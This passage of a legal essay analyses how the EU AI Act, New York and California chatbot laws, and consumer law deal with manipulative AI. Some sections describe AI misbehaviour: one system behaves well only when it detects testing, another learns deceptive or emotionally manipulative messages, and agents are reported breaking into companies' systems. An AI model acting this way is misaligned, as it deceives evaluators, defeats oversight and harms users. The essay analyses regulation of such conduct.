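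A regulator could avoid the dispute over "purposefully" by treating the wellness chatbot as deceptive, since it gives false information. The European Commission lists deceptive techniques separately and without that word, although "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" can also be read as applying it to both kinds of technique. This approach would not work against a chatbot that wears users down with relentless but truthful emotional pressure.

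### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) does not contain the word "purposefully", so the dispute matters less for children. It differs from Article 5(1)(a) in other ways too.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone | People who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| What the system does | Deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits the vulnerability by any means |
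| Distortion | Must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision | Must be material, but needs no separate proof of impairment |
| Harm | Significant, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The European Commission says the requirement for distortion is lower because these groups are less able to make informed decisions and protect themselves. One of its examples is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The toy can fall under the ban even if nothing about it is hidden or false. Another example is a system that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

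The list of vulnerabilities is closed. It can include temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness, which anyone may experience. A companion chatbot that exploits a lonely forty-year-old can therefore fall only under Article 5(1)(a), while one that exploits a lonely fifteen-year-old because of her age falls under Article 5(1)(b). When both bans seem to apply, the Commission gives Article 5(1)(a) precedence if the practice would work on people regardless of their vulnerability.

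The word "exploits" might reintroduce some element of intent. The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability, which suggests that intent is irrelevant. Yet it does not automatically treat a system as exploitative if biased training data make it disadvantage poor people by accident. The assessment changes if the provider knows about unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow but does not correct the problem. This is close to a knowledge standard, at least for biased systems.

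The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach where harm to vulnerable groups is uncertain, but this is hard to reconcile with its advice to read all the bans narrowly. A court could perhaps do both by defining vulnerable groups narrowly and requiring less certainty about harm to them.

### Safeguards and honest errors

The European Commission expects providers to adopt safeguards that neither ban mentions. For a general-purpose chatbot, these could include safe design, technical filters, restrictions on use and clear information for users. Deployers must not bypass these safeguards.

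Safeguards also affect whether the ban's conditions are met. If a system's manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the Commission does not treat it as purposeful, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. To judge whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission considers whether the company could have foreseen it and what the company did to prevent it. In practice, the ban therefore works much like a negligence rule, even though its wording refers to effects.

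For the same reason, ordinary errors usually fall outside the ban. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that nobody intended. According to the European Commission, such errors may not count as a deceptive technique if the provider warned users, installed appropriate safeguards and did not intend the system for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. A travel chatbot that invents a museum's opening hours is a clear example of an error outside the ban. The wellness company could not rely on this reasoning, because its chatbot gives health advice and training had rewarded the false reassurance.

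The safeguards argument has been easier to challenge since July 2026, when the European Union added the safeguards test to Article 5 for the two new bans only. A court might infer that safeguards are no defence to manipulation, which would make that ban stricter than the Commission suggests. But a court could sensibly consider foreseeability and precautions when deciding whether harm was "reasonably likely", so the Commission's approach may well survive.

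### A system that behaves well only under test

The European Commission's examples of deception include a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour during the evaluation and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and says the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. It takes the example from a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution and does not work through the ban's conditions, which are harder to apply to this case than the example suggests.

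Suppose the wellness chatbot gives careful medical advice whenever a conversation looks like a test, but discourages real users from seeing a doctor. A regulator would first have to show that the difference is not a coincidence. It could run pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they look like a test, and check whether the advice changes. It would also have to argue that good behaviour during a test can count as misleading information. That argument seems reasonable, since the test answers give evaluators a false picture of how the chatbot treats its users.

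The next step is to identify whose decision the deception distorted. The most natural answer is the evaluator's, because she approved a chatbot that she would otherwise have rejected. Her approval made the chatbot available to users, one of whom had a heart attack. Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to someone other than the person deceived.

The case could fail because the Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market. If the provider's own staff ran the evaluation before launch, the deception happened during the exempt phase, and the deceived evaluator worked for the company facing the fine. The regulator could reply that the company later released a system that still deploys the technique. The regulator's case would be much stronger if the chatbot also misled a customer or an authority that tested it after launch.

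The provider would probably argue that it could not have foreseen behaviour that its tests failed to reveal. That argument is less persuasive now that the Commission has published an example of this problem. A regulator could ask whether the provider checked if its model recognised when it was being tested, and whether it compared the test results with the model's conversations after launch.

In this example, the regulator could more simply base the case on what the chatbot told its users. Deception of the evaluator matters more when the hidden behaviour manipulates nobody, such as when an agent copies confidential files whenever it is unobserved. The regulator can then apply Article 5(1)(a) only by arguing that the system deceived its evaluator, and must still prove significant harm. A ban on manipulation is therefore a poor substitute for rules on loss of control.

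### Enforcement up to December 2026

Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether to allow fines against its own public bodies. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct a system will outnumber major fines in the Act's first year of enforcement. He adds that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

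Under the original scheme, national market surveillance authorities enforced the bans, and the European Data Protection Supervisor did so for EU institutions. The 2026 amendments moved many of the most important systems to the European Commission's AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also oversees AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions apply, for instance in law enforcement and parts of finance.

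The AI Office is therefore responsible for supervising ChatGPT, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. A national authority is normally responsible for a companion app that a start-up builds on another company's model, even if the app behaves identically to ChatGPT.

Sources differ on when enforcement could begin. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, while IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that the AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce the bans on 2 August 2026. Both may be right, because the Act's provisions on penalties began to apply a year before its chapter on market surveillance. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to an authority, and Help Net Security describes an online tool for complaints about systems the AI Office supervises. Complainants must identify themselves, but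 insiders can use a separate anonymous channel.

No case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) seems to have become public by December 2026, although a national authority may have opened one without announcing it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, about model providers' duties, such as those on safety, copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

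The best-known investigation concerns hacking. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems, and adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reported in November that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. The legal basis is unclear, but a ban on manipulation would be poorly suited to a break-in.

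The Commission has also used other laws when AI has visibly harmed individuals. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the same law to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on 2 December, the day the new image bans began to apply.

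### Whether the conditions are too hard to meet

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include "highly subjective elements". One such element is influence on how people form values and opinions, which the Commission lists among the effects of subliminal techniques. It is difficult to prove that a chatbot changed someone's opinion, and harder to prove that the new opinion led to a decision that caused serious harm. At each step, the defence can suggest a different cause. The company also usually holds the chat logs and test results that the regulator needs.

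Defenders of the ban usually reply that it is meant only for the worst cases. Influence is common in commerce, so without a harm threshold regulators could seek the Act's highest fines for much ordinary advertising. The European Commission points out that consumer, data protection and platform law still apply below the threshold. Violations may also be easier to prove than the list of conditions suggests, because regulators can act on likely harm and, on the Commission's reading, do not need to show intent.

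This reply works well for a pushy shopping assistant. It is less convincing for companion chatbots, where the damage may be psychological and gradual, users often have other troubles, and there may be no purchase. The regulator must then separate the chatbot's influence from other influences on the user, and the guidelines offer little help beyond a case-by-case assessment. The AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026, so the lack of known cases does not show that the critics are right. But the reply depends on readings of "purposefully" and "effect" that no court is bound to accept. If judges reject them, the ban will cover little of the manipulation that systems learn by themselves.

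## Laws that list forbidden chatbot conduct

Legislators can avoid most of these problems of proof by listing what a chatbot may not do. Suppose a fifteen-year-old says goodnight to a companion chatbot, and it answers that it will be lonely until she comes back. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited her age, distorted her behaviour, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. New York's new law forbids the answer itself because it suggests that the chatbot has human emotions.

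### From reminders to lists

The first American laws on companion chatbots relied on reminders and referrals. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* describes systems that remember personal details, adapt their personality to the user and keep people engaged. But the law it announces, article 47 of New York's General Business Law, mainly requires operators to refer users in crisis and to interrupt long sessions with a notice. The law protects adults as well as children, though a chatbot can still comply while flattering users and pleading with them.

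California's SB 243 has the same weakness. The official bill analysis, *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025), describes it as a response to "emotional manipulation risks". The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California enacts landmark age verification, social media warning and AI chatbot*. It requires a protocol for suicidal users, and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material, according to *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). A chatbot could meet all of these requirements and still beg a child not to end the conversation.

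California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), in the same year. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a ban on the technology for minors. That fear was reasonable, because a determined user can get most language models to misbehave at least once.

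In September 2026 Newsom signed a different bill, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents had sued, publicly supported the bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's law seven weeks later. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) counts twelve states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, the latest of them Hawaii.

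China's measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to adults as well as children. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, partly out of concern about addiction, covered public services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It listed forbidden behaviour and content, some of it political, and required providers to monitor users for signs of harmful use and intervene. A human operator would sometimes have to take over the conversation if a user seemed at risk of self-harm. A duty to intervene depends on what a provider can observe about the user, so the provider's intentions matter little, but the provider has to watch private conversations closely.

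### The two American lists

New York's list of forbidden chatbot conduct is in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. California's list is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the state's act, and applies from 1 July 2027. Both lists protect people under 18, and many of New York's twelve items overlap with California's fourteen.

| Conduct | New York | California |
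|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" | Claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" |
| Relationships | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Expressing or simulating romantic interest; claiming to understand the child through "a special or unique relationship" |
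| Flattery | "Flattery or sycophancy" | "Excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
| Emotional influence | Emotional appeals, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's emotions | "Encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support"; requesting gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship |
| Longer use | Outputs that optimise engagement and override safety guardrails | Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently |
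| Secrecy and isolation | Encouraging secrecy about the conversations, self-isolation or avoiding help | Encouraging the child to conceal usage; discouraging the child from telling an adult about health or safety concerns |

Both lists also cover sexual material and the encouragement of self-harm and disordered eating. California's list also covers encouraging a child to harm others. New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--B* (2026), an earlier version of New York's bill, covered "substantial physical harm to others", but the signed text leaves it out.

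### New York's strict rule

New York's law applies to any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It therefore covers ChatGPT as well as apps that companies market as friends. The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts chatbots for customer service, research or technical assistance if they cannot answer questions on anything else.

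The law does not require the attorney general to prove that an operator intended a listed output, knew about it or failed to take care. The operator of the wellness chatbot from the earlier sections could breach the law the first time the chatbot told a minor not to see a doctor, and careful testing would not be a defense.

The law forbids operators to provide "design features" that generate the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction. An operator could still argue that one strange reply in a million is an accident and not a feature. The attorney general would answer that "at any point" makes a single reply enough, and that every reply comes from the system's design. The attorney general probably has the better reading, although it makes the word "design" nearly redundant. If a court sided with the operator, the state might have to show that it could reproduce the output, much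 as under the EU's safeguards test.

The operator's knowledge matters only for the user's age. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. That definition alone would reward operators for never asking, but an operator may provide the listed features only if it has both used an approved method to check the user's age and the user is not a covered minor. The operator must therefore withhold those features from a 45-year-old who has not been through an age check. An operator that checks properly but mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult seems to comply.

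The approved methods come from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. The act takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to *New York Will Force Unskippable Warnings On Social Media* (Frieth, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Reclaim The Net. The chatbot law includes fallback rules for any period before the necessary regulations apply. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must delete the information after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

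The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not specify whether violations are counted per reply, per conversation or per child. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month with teenagers in New York, and one in ten thousand contains a listed output. If each of those 100 conversations counts as one violation, the operator risks penalties of up to $2.5 million a month. The attorney general can also demand the profits from a violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on those data. Parents can complain through a state website, but the law gives them no right to sue.

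### California's reasonable measures

California requires operators that admit children to take "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed conduct. A single forbidden reply is therefore evidence against an operator but does not prove a breach, because the state must also show that the operator's precautions were inadequate. This makes the requirement a duty to manage a risk, close to a negligence standard.

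National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports a maximum penalty of $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Prosecutors can therefore act against a careless company without proving intent. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must be serious.

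Operators must either determine users' ages or give all users the protections meant for children. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and later submit to independent audits. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already available by then. Until the audits begin, a prosecutor may have to rely heavily on the operator's own account of its precautions.

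California's transition from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a gap in protections for children. According to the legislature's summary, included in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the new act deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its list of forbidden conduct and most of its new safeguards do not apply until July. For those six months, the duty to remind children to take breaks appears to have no replacement. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

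### What a list catches and misses

Lists of forbidden conduct work best when the conduct is visible in a single reply. If a chatbot tells a child that it is human, or asks her not to mention their conversations to her mother, a screenshot may be enough to prove the violation, and nobody needs to reconstruct the child's state of mind. A developer can also search test conversations for such replies before launch and train the model to avoid them.

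Other items need more than a transcript of one conversation. New York forbids a chatbot to use information about a user's health or personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago. An investigator enforcing that rule needs the earlier conversation. The item on engagement is harder to enforce, because an investigator cannot tell from a reply whether the model produced it to prolong the session or whether it overrode a guardrail. Finding out would require the developer's training records or an experiment. Identifying flattery requires judgement, since "this is a wonderful essay" may be true.

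New methods of manipulation are a bigger problem. Suppose a chatbot learns in training that teenagers return sooner if it stops a story at an exciting moment. It doesn't claim to have feelings, flatter anyone or ask for secrecy. New York's attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, but only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and a cliffhanger does neither. If the developer keeps rewarding long conversations and only penalises the listed replies, training may push the model towards methods that are not on the list.

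California's law works better in such a case because it does not depend on its list alone. If the cliffhangers foreseeably cause severe psychological harm, the operator should find the risk in its assessment and reduce it. The law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these settings. A time limit works against any technique for keeping children online, including new ones.

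A list can also forbid harmless or useful conversation. Taken literally, New York's list stops a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, because the chatbot would be suggesting that it is a human character. It also stops a chatbot from introducing itself as a student's maths tutor, because that implies a professional relationship. A chatbot that names its favourite novel may be expressing a personal opinion, which the law forbids even when a child asks for it. The exemption for research and technical assistance does not cover a general-purpose chatbot, because it can talk about other things.

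New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the rule bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, when he asks how many painkillers are in a packet. California also requires memory to be off by default, but its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety. New York's attorney general might be able to add a similar exception by regulation, although it is doubtful that a regulation could create one that the statute lacks.

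Supporters of New York's law would dispute that much of this conversation is harmless. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group that helped develop the bill, objects to features that "simulate companionship". On that view, a chatbot's warmth is dangerous, even if every message is kind, because a child may come to depend on it. Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* cites surveys in which many children aged 11 to 16 attributed human-like consciousness and emotions to chatbots. This supports the ban on claiming feelings but is much weaker support for a ban on literary opinions.

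### Vague words

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's categories are broadly worded and partly undefined, and that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Associated Press also reports her concern that this could complicate enforcement. AFP's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Tech:NYC, a group representing the state's technology industry, which criticised the law's "vague language" and said that safety should not cut children off from tools that help them learn.

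In May, when the bill was still before the legislature, the Business Council, a New York employers' lobby, raised a related objection in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026). It argued that the bill's definitions were overbroad, would catch educational and research tools, and would effectively ban minors from using increasingly essential technology. The signed version has an exemption for research and technical assistance that the earlier Assembly version lacks. This resolves the objection for a single-purpose tool but not for ChatGPT, which many pupils use for homework. Because the law has no defence of reasonable care, an operator may well decide that excluding minors is cheaper than trying to make every reply comply.

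Hochul and Common Sense Media have mostly replied by pointing to the danger. At the signing, Hochul talked about a sixteen-year-old whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. That is a good argument for the items on self-harm and secrecy, which were not the vague ones. Dona Fraser of BBB National Programs, an industry accountability organisation, told Scary Mommy that guardrails added after the fact are not enough and that companies should build their products around known risks. She also said it must be possible to distinguish beneficial uses of AI from design features that create unnecessary risks. Critics say the New York list fails to make that distinction.

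A better reply is that the attorney general can issue regulations. These could, for instance, count praise as flattery only if it is insincere or out of proportion, which would bring New York close to California's wording. But regulations would take time, and the law applies from January. Until they are issued, operators must guess how the attorney general will read "sycophancy", and a cautious operator will probably make its chatbot rather cold.

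### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that regulate speech because of its content, and courts usually uphold such laws only if they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling purpose. Protecting children can be such a purpose, but it is less clear whether a ban on all flattery and all personal opinions is narrow enough.

Nobody seems to have challenged New York's chatbot law in court by December 2026, but related laws have been challenged. On 13 November NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued over a New York law that makes social media platforms display health warnings. NetChoice argues that the state is forcing its members to convey the government's message (Stempel, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*). A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law on First Amendment grounds in November 2025, and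 Colorado has appealed. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 24 November, in *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*, that NetChoice had also sued over a New York law that bars social media companies from delivering certain content to minors.

The Colorado ruling is only a rough guide to the chatbot law, because a warning label compels a company to publish the state's words, whereas New York's list mostly forbids a product from generating certain words. The suit over content for minors is the closer comparison. Frieth reports that the warning-label complaint also relies on the Fourteenth Amendment and attacks vague definitions of who is covered, an argument that opponents of the chatbot law could reuse. Vagueness is a more serious defect in a law about speech because it can lead people to censor themselves, which concerned the Supreme Court in *Counterman*.

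New York would probably defend its list as a rule about product design. The text's reference to "design features" supports this defense, and some items, such as the one on memory, concern how the product works. But most of the others define a feature by the content of its outputs. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs have no liberty to protect, but this would only partly help the state, because the company and its users do. Adults could also object to having to pass an age check for an ordinary conversation.

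A list has one advantage in litigation. Under New York's law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so a judge could remove the item on personal opinions and leave the ban on encouraging a child to keep secrets.

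## Consumer and data protection law applied to manipulation

New York's list and the EU's manipulation ban are new, but regulators have policed commercial influence for decades under older laws that also apply to AI, mostly without having to prove what the trader intended. Suppose a companion chatbot with a free one-month trial tells users on the last evening that it will forget them permanently unless they subscribe, although the company keeps every conversation for two years. Nobody at the company wrote the message; the model learned in training that such farewells bring in subscribers.

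### The average consumer

In the EU, the main law on such a message is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states have written into national law. Under its general test, a commercial practice is unfair if it both falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Professional diligence is roughly the skill and care that consumers may expect of an honest trader.

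The directive defines material distortion much as the AI Act does, except that the consumer's decision must be "transactional", such as buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product, or exercising a contractual right. A chatbot subscription counts as a product, because a consolidated text from the European Union (2026) includes digital services and digital content in that term.

More specific rules cover misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it contains false information about matters such as a product's main characteristics, or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer about them. It must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The chatbot's claim about its memory fits this definition well.

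All of these tests use the words "likely to", so a regulator has to judge how a typical consumer would react and does not have to find a subscriber whom the message persuaded. Under recital 18, this is not a statistical test. A practical reason for the rule is that Article 11 requires member states to let a court or authority prohibit an imminent practice, before any consumer can have changed their mind. It provides for such orders "even without proof of actual loss or damage or of intention or negligence".

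A careful trader can still breach the directive. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusively its own. The hotels had guaranteed this by contract but then let rooms to a competitor. The Court of Justice held that a misleading advertisement is unfair whether or not the trader met the standard of professional diligence. A company that had tried to stop its chatbot from giving false information about subscriptions would be in much the same position. The European Commission applies similar reasoning to dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they would not freely make. According to the law firm Wiggin's (2022) summary of the Commission's guidance, the directive does not require intent for these either.

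Fault still matters in two places. First, the directive leaves penalties to the member states, so a national law may require negligence for a fine, even though an order to stop requires none. Second, under the rule on aggressive practices, which covers harassment, coercion and undue influence, one factor is whether the trader exploited a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware". If a user has told the chatbot that her husband died, the company's servers hold that fact, but perhaps no employee knows it. A court would have to decide whether a stored record amounts to awareness. It could also rely on other factors, such as persistence, but it would find few precedents. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Commission itself accepts that enforcers have left this rule largely unexplored.

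### Cognitive biases and Compass Banca

EU consumer law defines the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Critics have long argued that few people meet this standard, especially online. In *Compass Banca*, an Italian court raised this criticism before the Court of Justice.

Compass Banca, a lender, offered customers a personal loan together with an optional insurance policy on unrelated risks, and they signed both contracts at the same time. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) reports that Italy's competition authority found that borrowers widely took the two for a single offer, an effect it attributed to "framing". The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. It found the bank's alternative commitments insufficient and fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. The Italian court asked whether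 the average consumer should still be *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, given research showing how often people decide irrationally.

The Court of Justice answered in November 2024, keeping the definition but accepting that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's capacity to decide. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, explains that the court relied on the word "reasonably", which does not require consumers to be perfectly observant. But the risk of a bias alone does not make a practice unfair. There must be proof that, in the specific situation, the practice "is of such a kind as to affect the consent" of a reasonably observant person, to the point of materially distorting their behaviour.

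The court also found that framing is not aggressive as such, because it involves no pressure. It might still be misleading, which the Italian courts had to assess in light of circumstances such as the borrowers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time they had to decide. If those courts found the practice unfair, the authority could impose a cooling-off period on the bank, provided that no less intrusive measure would work equally well.

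Hinrichs and De Hert think the threshold is rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently. They also say the judgment requires proof that behaviour "is materially distorted", which would seem to mean that showing a practice is "likely to" distort behaviour is no longer enough. That reading probably goes too far, because the phrase "of such a kind as to affect" concerns what a practice tends to do, and the court was interpreting a directive that refers to likelihood throughout. The judgment does mean that an authority cannot rely on general psychology. In the chatbot case, it might ask for the company's own experiments comparing sign-ups with and without the farewell message. Its case would also be easier than the Italian authority's, since the message is false and puts pressure on the user.

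### Interfaces and personal data

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. An interface that has this effect breaches the article even if the platform did not intend it. The decisions covered are not limited to purchases and could include whether to publish a post or change a setting.

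The European Union's *Recital 67*, which guides the article's interpretation, narrows its ban on dark patterns to practices that neither the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive nor the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers. The article also binds only online platforms, which store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. A companion app that holds private conversations does not disseminate them to the public, so the article probably does not cover it. The article is more likely to cover a chatbot inside a social network, although the operator could argue that the model's sentences are content and not part of the interface.

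The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. If that basis is consent, the person must have given it freely and with adequate information. If a chatbot coaxes a user into sharing her medical history, its operator therefore has a weak claim to consent. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, has published guidelines on dark patterns in social media. National Law Review's *EDPB on Dark Patterns* (2022) notes that the Board disapproves of enticing wording in privacy notices, with an example about choosing a profile photograph.

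In 2025 Italy's data protection regulator fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, mainly because the company lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no working age checks. The fine did not depend on whether Replika had manipulated anyone. The GDPR is most useful against manipulation that relies on information about the victim, such as a sales message that arrives when a user has described feeling depressed. It is less useful against a manipulative farewell message that works on nearly everybody, because that requires no profile of the user. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice also held that an authority may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

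### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. As of 4 December, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU still had to agree on a text, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the rules would apply twelve months after entry into force.

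The proposal would keep the average-consumer standard and the existing tests, but extend them in ways that matter for chatbots. The ban on dark patterns would apply to all traders, closing the gap for services that are not platforms, and would cover interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026)). Traders would also have to anticipate more kinds of vulnerability, including those arising from personal circumstances (The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). That might include loneliness, which the AI Act's closed list leaves out, although the AI Act would prevail if the two laws conflicted.

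Under the proposal, a feature can count as addictive design if the trader designed it to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists "simulated relationships" among the features that adults could disable, along with streaks and autoplay. A separate proposal, the Kids Act of September 2026, deals with minors.

Under another rule, if the provider of an AI shopping agent receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. An authority could check payments and logs without having to prove that the agent influenced anyone.

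Courts and authorities would also be able to demand information about the design of an online practice and its effect on consumers' behaviour, as Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. This information would help provide the kind of evidence that *Compass Banca* requires. In large cross-border cases, the Commission itself could investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

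Some members of the European Parliament want stricter rules. Kathleen Van Brempt objects in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an "off" switch hidden in the settings makes users responsible for resisting a design meant to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly turns them on. That seems the better default for simulated relationships, since a person can judge the risk more calmly before the relationship has begun. It would be an odd rule for a companion app, though, because customers use the app for the simulated relationship.

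### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency, enforces it. The FTC's 1983 policy statement gives deception three elements:

1. The company makes a representation, omits something or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. The likely victims are consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
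3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

The act itself defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither the unfairness test nor the deception test requires intent. The companion chatbot's false farewell meets the deception test, for much the same reasons as in the EU.

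The FTC settled an unfairness case about AI with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, in December 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it, but did not claim that the company intended the harm. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Although the case did not involve persuasion, it shows the FTC holding a company responsible for an AI system's foreseeable mistakes.

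Unfairness can also cover losses that the EU's manipulation ban probably misses. The FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial, so a shopping assistant that tricks two million customers out of €10 each would be a plausible target. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional impact is not ordinarily substantial harm, although a risk to health or safety can be. The case against a chatbot that makes users miserable is therefore weaker than the case against one that leads them to harm themselves.

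As in Europe, fault matters more when the regulator seeks money. The FTC can order a company to stop its conduct without proving fault. But since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it can usually get refunds for a breach of section 5 alone only after an administrative order. It must then also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

### Eight states against OpenAI

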